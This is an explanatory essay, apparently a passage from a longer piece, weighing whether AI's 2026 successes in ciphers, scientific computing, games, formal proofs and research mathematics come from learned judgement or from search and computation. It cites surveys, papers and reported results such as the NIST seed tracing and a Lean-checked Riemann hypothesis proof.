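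In *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, Schneier (2026) takes a similar case as evidence that AI is good at things that involve "lots of searching and testing". The cipher is two lines of 32 numbers in a 1653 book by Sir Thomas Urquhart. The testing company Vals AI says in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) that the model "appears to have actually solved it", but a reader of Schneier's blog soon posted a link to an attempted refutation.

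With only 64 numbers and a free choice of rules, somebody who tests enough rules may find one that produces a readable message by accident. That danger is much smaller for the Marmont letter, where Church told Live Science there was "essentially zero chance" of a wrong key producing coherent text that also matched the history. Searching and testing therefore works best when a wrong answer is easy to recognise. Some ciphers on Tomokiyo's list remain unsolved, and Tomokiyo expects a few to stay that way for years because there is too little relevant data to help AI solve them, so the obstacle there isn't a shortage of processing power.

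### A survey of 2,507 comparisons

Individual successes are a biased sample, because people publicise the cases where a model wins. Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026) took a more systematic approach in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, searching five databases for scientific papers, published between 2000 and early 2025, that compared at least two methods on the same task. Of 880 such papers, 268 reported both how well the methods performed and something about the resources needed to run them. These 268 papers contained 2,507 comparisons in 27 disciplines. People extracted the results, and GPT-4 then checked them for errors.

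Manso and colleagues sorted the methods into three families. They counted a method as AI if it was built on a neural network. Scientific computing covered programs based on known laws or mechanisms, such as airflow simulations. Traditional statistics covered other ways of finding patterns in data, from logistic regression, which fits a simple formula, to random forests, which combine many decision trees.

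Many of the comparisons were between methods of the same family. In 1,122 comparisons, AI replaced a method from one of the other two families.

| Result when AI replaced the older method | Traditional statistics (825 comparisons) | Scientific computing (297 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Better and cheaper | 13.9% | 41.1% |
| Better but costlier | 59.6% | 6.7% |
| Worse but cheaper | 2.8% | 44.8% |
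| Worse and costlier | 23.6% | 7.4% |

AI performed about 23 per cent better on average than traditional statistical methods and used about ten times as much computation. In one of the less successful cases, a neural network replaced a statistical method for predicting how much heat spent nuclear fuel gives off. The average error rose from 4.28 to 5.56, and training took about 32 times as long.

This half of the survey is less useful for judging between the two views than the sample size suggests. Random forests and logistic regression also learn from data, so these comparisons are between one kind of learning and another. Since AI usually won by using more computation, a defender of the older-abilities view can credit part of its advantage to raw calculation, but only part, because logistic regression given ten times the computation would still fit the same simple formula. In nearly a quarter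 of the comparisons, the extra computation brought no improvement.

The comparison with scientific computing is more informative, because people wrote those programs step by step. AI needed less calculation in 86 per cent of these comparisons, and on average it needed about 614 times less. In 41 per cent of cases, AI did less calculation and got a better answer, which can't be the result of calculating faster. The network must have learned a shorter way to reach the answer.

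Measuring gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space, comes close to pure scanning. Physicists match a detector's signal against a large bank of wave shapes calculated in advance. George and Huerta trained a neural network to estimate the source's properties directly from the signal. It ran about 10,000 times faster than the older program, but its average error was 22 per cent, compared with 18 per cent. The older program's more thorough search made it more accurate, but the network was useful because it could make its estimates without one.

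Older software can also scan data, and usually does more scanning than a learned model. So if a learned model is more accurate on the same data with no more computation, scanning alone can't explain the difference.

### How far the survey can be trusted

AI's record against scientific computing has improved. Before 2012, AI was better and cheaper in 22 per cent of comparisons, and cheaper but worse in 76 per cent. In 2020–2024 it was better and cheaper in nearly half, and cheaper but worse in 35 per cent. The older program still performed better in 41 per cent of comparisons in that later period. Against traditional statistics, the share of comparisons in which AI was worse and costlier has stayed at about 22 per cent since 2016.

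The results also vary with the kind of problem. AI was better and cheaper in 38 per cent of comparisons in Earth and space sciences but only 22 per cent in physical modelling sciences, such as chemistry and fluid dynamics, although researchers in both groups compared it with nearly the same mix of older methods. Manso and colleagues suggest that some problems have regularities that are easier for a network to learn, or that the older methods are more mature in some fields. In 79 further comparisons, researchers kept the older program and added a network to part of it, and 70 per cent of these combinations were better and cheaper.

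The data probably overstate AI's performance. Researchers have less reason to publish when their new network loses to an established program, and they may put more effort into tuning the network than the program. Manso and colleagues found no sign that papers left out cost figures more often when AI performed badly, but that check can't detect unpublished results. AI was both worse and costlier in only 11 per cent of the comparisons that gave numerical costs, against 19 per cent overall.

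The figure of 614 is also less reliable than it looks, because it combines 137 comparisons that measure savings in different ways. The median saving was about 330 times. In the gravitational-wave example, the saving covers the time to run the finished network but not the time to train it. A network that takes as long to train as 1,000 simulations take to run saves no time until someone has used it about 1,000 times. The average performance gain of 26 per cent must come largely from some large wins, since AI did better than scientific computing in slightly under half of all comparisons.

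The survey's papers also stop in early 2025. Most of the networks in them are specialised for one task, so the survey doesn't show how current language models would compare. Unlike a specialised network, a language model can also write and run a simulation when that is the better method.

### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is a good test of what a learned model adds, because the older software is excellent. A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes. For each box, a program uses the laws of physics to calculate how the wind, temperature, pressure and moisture will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast day. Forecasters often run many versions with slightly different starting conditions to see how uncertain the outcome is. Manso and colleagues note that such a set of forecasts can use millions of processor-hours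 a day.

Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which appeared in 2023, instead uses a neural network trained on 39 years of past weather. The network takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Each prediction becomes input for the next, so 40 steps give a ten-day forecast, which takes less than a minute to produce on one specialised chip. GraphCast was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on about 90 per cent of the 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time tested.

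GraphCast and the conventional forecasting system start from the same kind of data, but the conventional system does far more arithmetic. GraphCast has learned how weather patterns usually develop, so it can take six-hour steps without calculating everything that happens in between.

GraphCast still depends on the older software. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave large gaps in the data. The European Centre fills them with a physical model, developed over decades of conventional forecasting, to produce a complete record of past weather. GraphCast learned from that record, and it needs a similar reconstruction of today's weather as its starting point.

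GraphCast's lead over the European Centre's program comes from what it learned, but most of its lead over a person with pencil and paper is one computers have had for 70 years. During the First World War, Lewis Fry Richardson spent weeks calculating a six-hour forecast by hand, and the result was badly wrong. By the 1950s, computers could calculate forecasts in time to be useful, using methods that people had programmed.

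## Trying many possibilities

The first designs for chess programs date from about the same time as the first useful computer weather forecasts. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) traces the standard design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. One part of the program looks ahead through possible moves, and another scores the resulting positions.

The possible moves form a search tree, which branches at every turn. If there are *b* choices at each of *d* steps, the tree has *b*ᵈ paths. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and a game lasts about 80 moves, counting each side's moves separately. That makes roughly 35⁸⁰ possible games, a number with 124 digits. Go has about 250 choices per turn and 150 moves per game, which gives a number with 360 digits.

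Faster hardware barely helps against this kind of growth. Looking two moves further ahead in chess multiplies the number of paths by 35 × 35, or 1,225, so even a computer a thousand times as fast couldn't quite search two moves further in the same time.

Pruning, which means dropping branches without exploring them, helps much more. Suppose a chess program has found a move that keeps the game level. It then considers another move and finds a reply that would make it lose its queen. It can skip the opponent's other replies, because one good reply is enough to rule the move out. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, it can look 12 moves ahead by checking about 3.7 billion positions instead of 3.4 billion billion. At 200 million positions a second, that takes 18 seconds instead of more than 500 years.

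Deep Blue could work at about that speed. Its designers chose about 8,000 features of a position for it to score, such as the safety of the king, and set most of their values by hand. People had therefore programmed both its search and its evaluation of positions.

### Learned judgement in Go

The same design failed at Go, where there are far more branches and nobody could write a good scoring rule. From 2006, programmers had more success with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out a sample of possible games, partly at random, and spends more time on moves that have turned out well. Plaat, who had been taught that a program must try every move, describes the shock of seeing a method deliberately skip some and play much better. But Go programs then stayed at strong amateur level for years.

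DeepMind's AlphaGo added learned judgement to this search. One neural network trained on about 30 million positions from games between strong players until it could often predict the next move, then improved by playing against itself. A second network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. If the first network reduces 250 legal moves to five worth examining, looking six moves ahead involves 15,625 paths instead of 244 trillion. The second network lets the program stop there instead of playing to the end of the game.

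David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2016 that AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion, Fan Hui, while evaluating thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. That March, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Experts had expected this to take at least another ten years.

People search far less than either machine, at least when a game is new to them. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave more than 1,000 people a total of 121 board games, nearly all unfamiliar. In one experiment, people judged from the rules alone who was likely to win. The program that best imitated them looked only one move ahead and simulated about six games. It explained 81 per cent of the variation in people's judgements. Monte Carlo tree search explained only 60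 per cent, although it examined almost 10,000 times as many positions. Since people search so little, search is an obvious candidate for the source of the machines' advantage.

### Taking the search away

Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, tested how well a chess program could play with judgement alone. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They used the resulting estimates, about 15 billion in total, to train a network with 270 million weights. The network scores every legal move once and picks the best.

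| System | Judgement | Search | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | About 8,000 features that people chose | Up to about 200 million positions a second | Beat the world chess champion |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Networks that learned from human games and self-play | Thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue | Beat Lee Sedol at Go, 4–1 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network (2024) | A network that learned from Stockfish's estimates | None beyond scoring each legal move | Rated 2,895 at fast chess against people |

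The network's Lichess rating of 2,895 is grandmaster level, so a machine can play fast chess about as well as very strong people without looking ahead. Its rating against other programs was only 2,299. Those programs do look ahead, and they are probably better than people at punishing an occasional blunder.

The network played without searching, but in training it learned to reproduce estimates that Stockfish had made by searching. Stockfish searched for a twentieth of a second per estimate, or about 24 years of processor time in total. When the network rated several moves as near-certain wins, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among them, because otherwise the network sometimes made aimless moves without finishing the game.

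AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version of AlphaGo that learned only from self-play, played far better with search than without it. On DeepMind's rating scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, the full program scored 5,185 and the network alone scored 3,055. The version of AlphaGo that beat the professional Fan Hui had scored 3,144, and Crazy Stone, one of the best older search programs, about 1,900. Learned judgement alone was therefore close to professional standard, and search took the program far beyond any person. But search without that judgement had never got past amateur level.

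### A thousand attempts

Language models can search in a cruder way, by attempting the same problem many times. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Speed can make up for a moderate lack of skill, but not for a near-total one. If each independent attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is 63 per cent. If each attempt has a one in a billion chance, a thousand attempts have only about a one in a million chance of producing a success, and it would take a billion attempts to reach 63 per cent.

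A model's attempts at a problem are rarely independent, because they all come from the same weights. Suppose a model succeeds 20 per cent of the time on half the problems and never on the rest. Its average success rate is 10 per cent, so the formula would predict that at least one of 100 attempts almost always succeeds, but 100 attempts at each problem would solve only half of them.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) measured the effect of repeated attempts with models that are now very old. A small model, Gemma 2B, solved 0.02 per cent of a set of programming problems at the first attempt and 7.1 per cent in 10,000 attempts, a gain of more than 300 times. It would have solved 86 per cent if every problem had been equally hard for it. Stronger models reached more useful success rates. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9 per cent of a set of real software faults in one attempt and 56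 per cent in 250, when the best single-attempt result by any system was 43 per cent.

Those programming results depended on a verifier, in this case software tests that could pick out the programs that worked. On mathematics problems, with 10,000 attempts at each question, Llama 3 models produced at least one right answer to over 95 per cent of the questions. But when Brown and colleagues chose answers without a verifier, for example by taking the most common one, the results stopped improving after a few hundred attempts. If the right answer turns up once in a thousand attempts and the model makes the same mistake in a third of them, the most common answer will be wrong.

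### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything new

Developers also use repeated attempts to train models to reason. In this form of reinforcement learning, a model tries problems with checkable answers, and the training adjusts its weights to make whatever led to right answers more likely. Yue and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training gives models new reasoning ability or only makes them more likely to produce solutions they could already find.

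They compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. With one attempt, the trained models did better, as expected. With enough attempts, often a hundred or more, the "base" models without this training overtook them. An invented case with two problems shows how this can happen.

| | Easy problem, one attempt | Hard problem, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
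|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99% | 0% | 49.5% | 50% |

The training has nearly doubled the score on a single attempt, but the model has lost a rare solution to the hard problem. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning, and that current reinforcement learning methods had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

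One reply was that the base models were sometimes guessing. The answers to many mathematics problems are short numbers, which a model can reach by luck or faulty reasoning if it has hundreds of attempts. Wen and colleagues (2025) used another model to check the reasoning, and counted an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on recent competition problems at every number of attempts they tried. The result depends on how well a model can judge reasoning, but it weakens the claim that the base model could already solve those problems.

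Other researchers thought the training had been too short or the problems too familiar. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. It then solved some puzzles that the base model had failed at every attempt. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model some invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it to combine two of them. The model then solved some combinations of three or more, which it had not practised. In this case, reinforcement learning seems to have done more than make the model's existing answers more likely.

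Zhang and colleagues offered a way to reconcile these results in December 2025. In experiments where they controlled everything a model was trained on, reinforcement learning extended what the model could do only when the practice problems were slightly too hard for it. Training on problems it could already solve only made it more reliable. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from small models and artificial tasks, and the companies with the leading models of 2026 generally don't release the base versions needed for a direct test.

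People disagree partly about what it means for a base model to be "able" to solve a problem. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. Saying that it can solve a problem is therefore meaningful only if the number of attempts is limited. Yue and colleagues found that, with a limit of 256 attempts, speed and a verifier could often replace what reinforcement learning had added. This gives some support to the view that AI's advantages come mainly from what computers could already do before 2022, but the support is limited because the base model's 2 per cent chance of success was itself a learned ability.

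### Old checkers and new proofs

The strictest verifiers are proof checkers. Someone writes a proof in a formal language, and the checker confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by a small set of rules. Nicolaas de Bruijn began work on one of the first, Automath, in the late 1960s. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. If 1,000 known results could apply at each of 20 steps, there would be 10⁶⁰ sequences to try.

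Older programs occasionally found a proof by themselves. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, after searching for about eight days. For long proofs, though, people had to write out the steps. The team that verified seL4, the core of an operating system, needed about 20 person-years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software, so fuzzers had already been searching them for flaws (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

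OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how fuzzing tests became formal statements and Claude had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the tested program fail. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all, but a proof can because it deals with whole classes of inputs at once. The proof checker Rocq, whose first version dates from the 1980s, then checked the result. During this work, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared repairs for them.

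A program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. Writing that much takes many copies of the model running for a long time, which computers could already do with other programs before 2022. But running the proof assistant Rocq on faster computers would not have produced any of those lines.

The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry: 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. Its proof is about 15,000 pages long, according to Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem*. In 2012, Georges Gonthier and colleagues finished a formal proof of one early part, the odd order theorem, after six years of work. The original proof of that theorem was about 255 pages long. At the same rate per page, a similar team would need about 350 years to formalize the whole classification.

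In a 2024 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, a user of the proof checker Lean called it "hopeless" to get people to do the whole job because the proof was so long, and suggested it as a challenge for AI. The user thought the proof's arguments were more elementary than those behind Fermat's Last Theorem. This supports the view that AI's advantages come mainly from what computers could already do before 2022, since people knew how to do the work but there was too much of it.

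In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic counts 30,300 theorems that they proved along the way, and the final proof uses 29,500 of them, about 97 per cent. A blind search would have proved a vast number of useless theorems for each useful one, so the agents clearly had a good idea of which theorems they would need. The count leaves out failed attempts, so it doesn't show how much trial and error each theorem took.

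The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. If a model wrote that many lines and got 99.9 per cent of them right, 13,000 would be wrong. Lean rejects a faulty step at once, so an agent can try again before building on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the finished proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no placeholders for missing proofs.

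A proof checker can't establish whether someone has proved the right thing. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had an AI model formalize part of the company's software and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) accept that the bugs were real, but point out that proofs of this kind cover only a formal model of the program and a statement of what it should do. For example, a proof that a library never crashes would still hold if the library always returned the wrong answer. They think that writing these models and statements well has become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce.

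### The guess and the calculation

Claude's discovery that the elliptic-curve seeds came from a random number generator started from a clock can also be divided into a guess and a calculation. *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* (Valsorda) had described the puzzle as "an historical password cracking challenge"; solving it meant scrambling one English sentence after another until the output matched. Anthropic employees had tried this. According to *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026), one of them then gave Claude the problem without mentioning the sentence theory.

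Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, sets out the steps in Anthropic's account:

1. Claude guessed that the software behind the seeds had used a random number generator from a standard C programming library of the 1990s.
2. It wrote a program to test whether pieces of each seed looked like consecutive outputs of such a generator.
3. In some seeds, every 32-bit piece began with a zero. The odds against this happening by chance were about 5,810 to one, but a generator called lrand48 always produces it, because its outputs have only 31 bits.
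4. The generator repeatedly multiplies an internal number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder. Claude used a method called LLL to recover that internal number from the digits of the other seeds.
5. It ran the generator backwards until it reached a starting value, which turned out to be a clock reading.

Ten seeds traced back to times between May 1997 and April 1998. Four others seemed to date from February 1984, but in its account Claude doubled the clock reading and got 17 April 1998.

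Computers in 2000 could easily have done the calculation. Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász had published LLL in 1982, and it could handle a problem this small. Someone who had never heard of LLL could instead have tried every second of 1997 and 1998 as the clock reading. The latest match in Valsorda's list is the 7,026th candidate after a clock reading, and each candidate takes 20 outputs from the generator, so covering both years would take about 9 trillion outputs. A machine producing 10 million a second would finish in about ten days. Working out which candidates gave valid curves required state-of-the-art methods in 1997, but a searcher could skip that step and compare each candidate with the published seeds.

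So for more than 20 years, the missing piece was the right guess. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, is less impressed by Claude's guess and calls the search for possibilities "sorta brute force at a higher level of abstraction". Claude did test a list of guesses, but according to InternetUA's *Claude розкрив таємницю АНБ за 30 хвилин* (2026), the list had only 34 combinations of generators and pieces of data, which a person could have typed out in an afternoon. It was more important that the list included the right combination, and Claude had to know something about 1990s programming to put it there.

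Plenty of programmers have used these generators, so that knowledge wasn't beyond people. Claude may also have benefited from a prompt that left out the story about a joke sentence. About half of the valid seeds that the generator produced never appeared in the standards, and Valsorda tried several explanations for this, but none fit. Anyone can now regenerate the full list in minutes, but nobody has guessed the rule for which seeds were used.

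## The mathematics results of 2026

Claude traced the elliptic-curve seeds with one good guess, which a short calculation confirmed. A hard theorem usually takes a long series of good guesses, and nobody may know whether the first was right until the last one works. Research mathematics is therefore a more demanding test of whether AI succeeds by judging ideas well or by trying a great many. Mathematicians have also debated this question in more detail than most other experts, because in 2026 AI solved problems that some of them had spent years on.

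### The unit distance conjecture

Suppose someone marks *n* points on a flat sheet and counts the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with one-unit spacing, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance, so there are about 2*n* pairs. In 1946 Paul Erdős found that finer grids give more pairs. If one unit is √65 times the spacing, each point away from the edge has 16 such neighbours, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each sum gives eight neighbours. The grid then has about 8*n* pairs.

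Numbers that are the sum of two squares in more ways give each point more neighbours but need bigger grids. As a result, the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed root of *n*, even the hundredth root, where *n* is the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this by showing that in some arrangements the average number of neighbours grows at least as fast as a fixed root of *n*.

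According to *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier and Rafi, 2026), most mathematicians had expected the grid to be close to the best arrangement, so they generally tried to prove the conjecture rather than disprove it. The new construction, mentioned earlier, draws on algebraic number theory, the study of number systems larger than the whole numbers.

Trying more grids on a faster computer would not have produced this construction, so breadth of knowledge mattered more than patience. Patience probably helped too, because a mathematician might hesitate to spend a year trying to disprove something most colleagues believe, whereas very little is lost when a model's attempt fails.

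### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns rules that use polynomials to move points. One such rule sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*), and another polynomial rule undoes it by sending (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*). A rule's Jacobian determinant measures how much the rule stretches or shrinks a small region around each point. For the first rule, the determinant is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial rule undoes the original.

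An AI-generated counterexample has shown that this is false. Schneier and Rafi point out that it was quick to check. It's enough to calculate the determinant and find two different points that the rule sends to the same place, because then no other rule can reverse it. Algebra programs could do such calculations decades ago.

The hard part was finding the right polynomials. Three polynomials in three variables, with terms up to the seventh degree, have 360 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, the number of candidates would have 172 digits. Schneier and Rafi think the AI combined "some sort of intuition acquired through machine learning" with a lot of computational search. They infer this from the result, but something must have narrowed the search, since no computer could check that many candidates.

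### Gowers on failed attempts

In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten more results. One concerns sets of points in which every pair is joined by a line in one of *k* colours. If such a set is large enough, it must contain a triangle of a single colour. The minimum size that guarantees this is 6 points for two colours and 17 for three. OpenAI's model proved that this minimum grows faster than exponentially as *k* increases.

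In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) tried to explain why models had solved these problems and not others. Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, had once worked on the colouring problem and didn't necessarily expect to see it solved. Still, he thought models could not yet be better than people at every part of mathematics, because they work so fast that they would then have produced far more results.

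Gowers doubts that models have a special talent for finding examples and counterexamples, even though nearly all the most famous results were of this kind. This is partly because it's hard to say what counts as one. Vinogradov's theorem is a claim that something exists, namely a number beyond which every odd number is the sum of three primes, but nobody would call the theorem an example. Whether an example is a *counter*example also depends on what people expected. Some mathematicians believed the answer to the colouring problem grew only exponentially, but Gowers had been looking for faster growth.

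Proving almost any general theorem also involves searching, perhaps for a stronger statement that is easier to prove or for a property that links the assumptions to the conclusion. A special talent for finding things should therefore help with proofs of every kind.

Gowers instead starts from two strengths that models clearly have. They know a great deal of mathematics, so they are likely to find any solution that uses a fairly standard argument. And "simply by virtue of being a computer", a model works fast enough to get through many failed attempts. Together these strengths would suit problems best solved by trying many ideas, not necessarily new ones, until one works. People would do better where they have to dig deeper into a problem until they understand it.

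Some ways of looking for an example fit this description better than others. A model could easily go through a stock of standard examples, pick an object at random, or build one step by step to meet a series of easy requirements. Other methods depend on judging whether the search is making progress. For example, a mathematician may try to prove that no example exists and learn from where the proof fails, or keep correcting a wrong guess.

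As evidence, Gowers cites how experts reacted to several of the solutions. They were amazed at first, then decided that the approaches were not very novel and that a suitable expert could have found them with the right small hint. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because finding the hint may have been most of the difficulty, as it was with the elliptic-curve seeds, and experts who already know the answer may underestimate how hard it was to find.

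### Pruning the search for a proof

If people keep an advantage for a while, Gowers expects it to be on problems with a deep search tree and many branches. If a proof takes 30 steps and each step has ten plausible ideas, there are 10³⁰ possible paths, but someone who can narrow the ten ideas to the best two has only about a billion to consider. Gowers calls this ability to tell when one is making progress a "nose".

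In August, Gowers thought models still fell slightly short. ChatGPT often suggested approaches that looked much less promising after careful thought. It also repeatedly said it had reduced the problem to a narrower question, which sounded encouraging at first but less so after five such reductions without obvious progress.

Gowers gives two reasons why models might not easily learn to tell good directions from bad ones. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so they contain few examples of either. A model that can search extensively also has less need to rule out bad directions early. It might succeed by methods that would be hopelessly inefficient for a person, and the inefficiency might become obvious only on harder problems.

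But Gowers also accepts that the ability might emerge as developers train larger models, perhaps within a year or two. People mostly learn it by doing research rather than by reading about other people's research. Reinforcement learning also lets models learn by doing, and Gowers suggests a version that penalises a model for exploring too many dead ends or for taking the answer from the literature.

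This ability is hard to test for because an apparently deep idea may come from a paper in the training data. Gowers proposes giving a carefully designed set of problems to weaker models that have seen less of the mathematical literature, and looking at which ones they solve. If the models rely on search, they should do well on problems with many shallow paths and badly on those that need a long series of good choices.

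Gowers would also be convinced by a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. That problem resembles the card game Set, in which each card has four features with three possible values, such as red, green or purple. Players look for three cards on which each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. The largest collection without such a trio has 20 of the 81 cards. With *n* features there are 3ⁿ cards, and before 2016 the best upper limits on the size of a collection with no such trio were only slightly below 3ⁿ. A short argument then reduced the limit to about 2.756ⁿ. Its method was unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying, and other mathematicians quickly found uses for it.

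### Recombining known ideas

Schneier and Rafi thought AI had not yet produced anything like a new theory. They described its results as either counterexamples or new uses of known techniques, and said none needed "an extensive new theory". Much of mathematics advances when someone identifies the objects that matter to a question and develops a theory of them. Schneier and Rafi thought models were weak at this but expected that to change "sooner rather than later".

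Schneier and Rafi agree with much of what Gowers wrote, but they give the models more credit. They consider choosing the right direction and noticing an unexpected connection forms of creativity, and compare them with the abilities behind AI's success at Go. If they are right, even recombining old ideas depends on learned ability.

The results on fluids show how much AI can achieve by extending known methods. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop an infinite value, or "blow up", in a finite time. In September, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI to extend an approach by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which Tao described as one of the major promising ones. The approach adds smaller and smaller ripples to a flow, and each set of ripples grows by drawing on the larger ones. Their result was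 for related equations and allowed an outside force to act on the fluid.

By 20 November they had a proof for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) says the proof follows one of the paths that experts expected, which is to calculate an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact one lies close to it. The proof therefore depended on numerical calculation, which computers could do before 2022, and followed a general plan that people already knew.

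Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is designed to work by trial and error. A language model proposes changes to a program, and the system scores the results and builds on the best. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. At three months each, the 23 improvements would have taken an expert nearly six years, so AlphaEvolve's main advantage was the number and range of problems it could work on.

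### What a single prompt can contain

Gowers argued in August that models with no weaknesses would produce a flood of results. Something like that happened in October, when OpenAI published solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given an unreleased model, about 9 per cent. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt, and puts their number at 377.

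The number of prompts shows how little people had to help, but not how much the model searched. If the problems were equally hard and the model made 100 independent attempts at each before answering, it could solve 9 per cent of them with a 0.1 per cent chance of success per attempt. A model that made only one attempt at each problem would need to be about 100 times as likely to succeed on each attempt to produce the same 372 results.

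An earlier result better shows what can happen after one prompt. In August, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee, asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. There are 50,847,534 primes below a billion, and a standard formula overestimates this by only about 1,700. The size of such errors depends on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the points where it equals zero. According to the hypothesis, all the zeros that matter lie on a single line.

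Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6 per cent to at least 67.2 per cent. After Sumner told it to try again, Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. If they all worked the whole time, that one prompt led to about 270 eight-hour days of work.

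The copies wrote hundreds of short programs and ran about 2,400 commands, or 40 each. This was nothing like Deep Blue's search through millions of positions a second, and most of the effort must have gone into deciding what to calculate. The resulting paper, by Claude (2026), relies partly on long-established tools, including a nineteenth-century theorem from linear algebra. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the paper AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes, but stressed that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof.

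### The Riemann hypothesis

Three months later Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis and a more general version. Alpöge released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

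The argument is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in the 1960s for a simpler version of the problem. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, with a tenfold zero counted ten times. So if such a polynomial has a tenfold zero at every solution of an equation, the equation has at most ten solutions. The method gets its power from repeated zeros, which have no obvious equivalent for ordinary whole numbers.

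*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who contributed what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the right setting for the full problem. From there Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge. They were considering chains of theta lifts (operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another) as a substitute for repeated zeros. Claude suggested that for a sum over primes up to *X*, the chain should have √*X* links, or 1,000 links for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this one suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

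If this account is right, Claude contributed at least one unusual idea and didn't just write out Alpöge's plan. But Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and described only a few of the suggestions that worked. Without knowing how many other suggestions Claude made, we can't tell whether it had a good sense of what would work or just produced many strange ideas for an expert to choose from.

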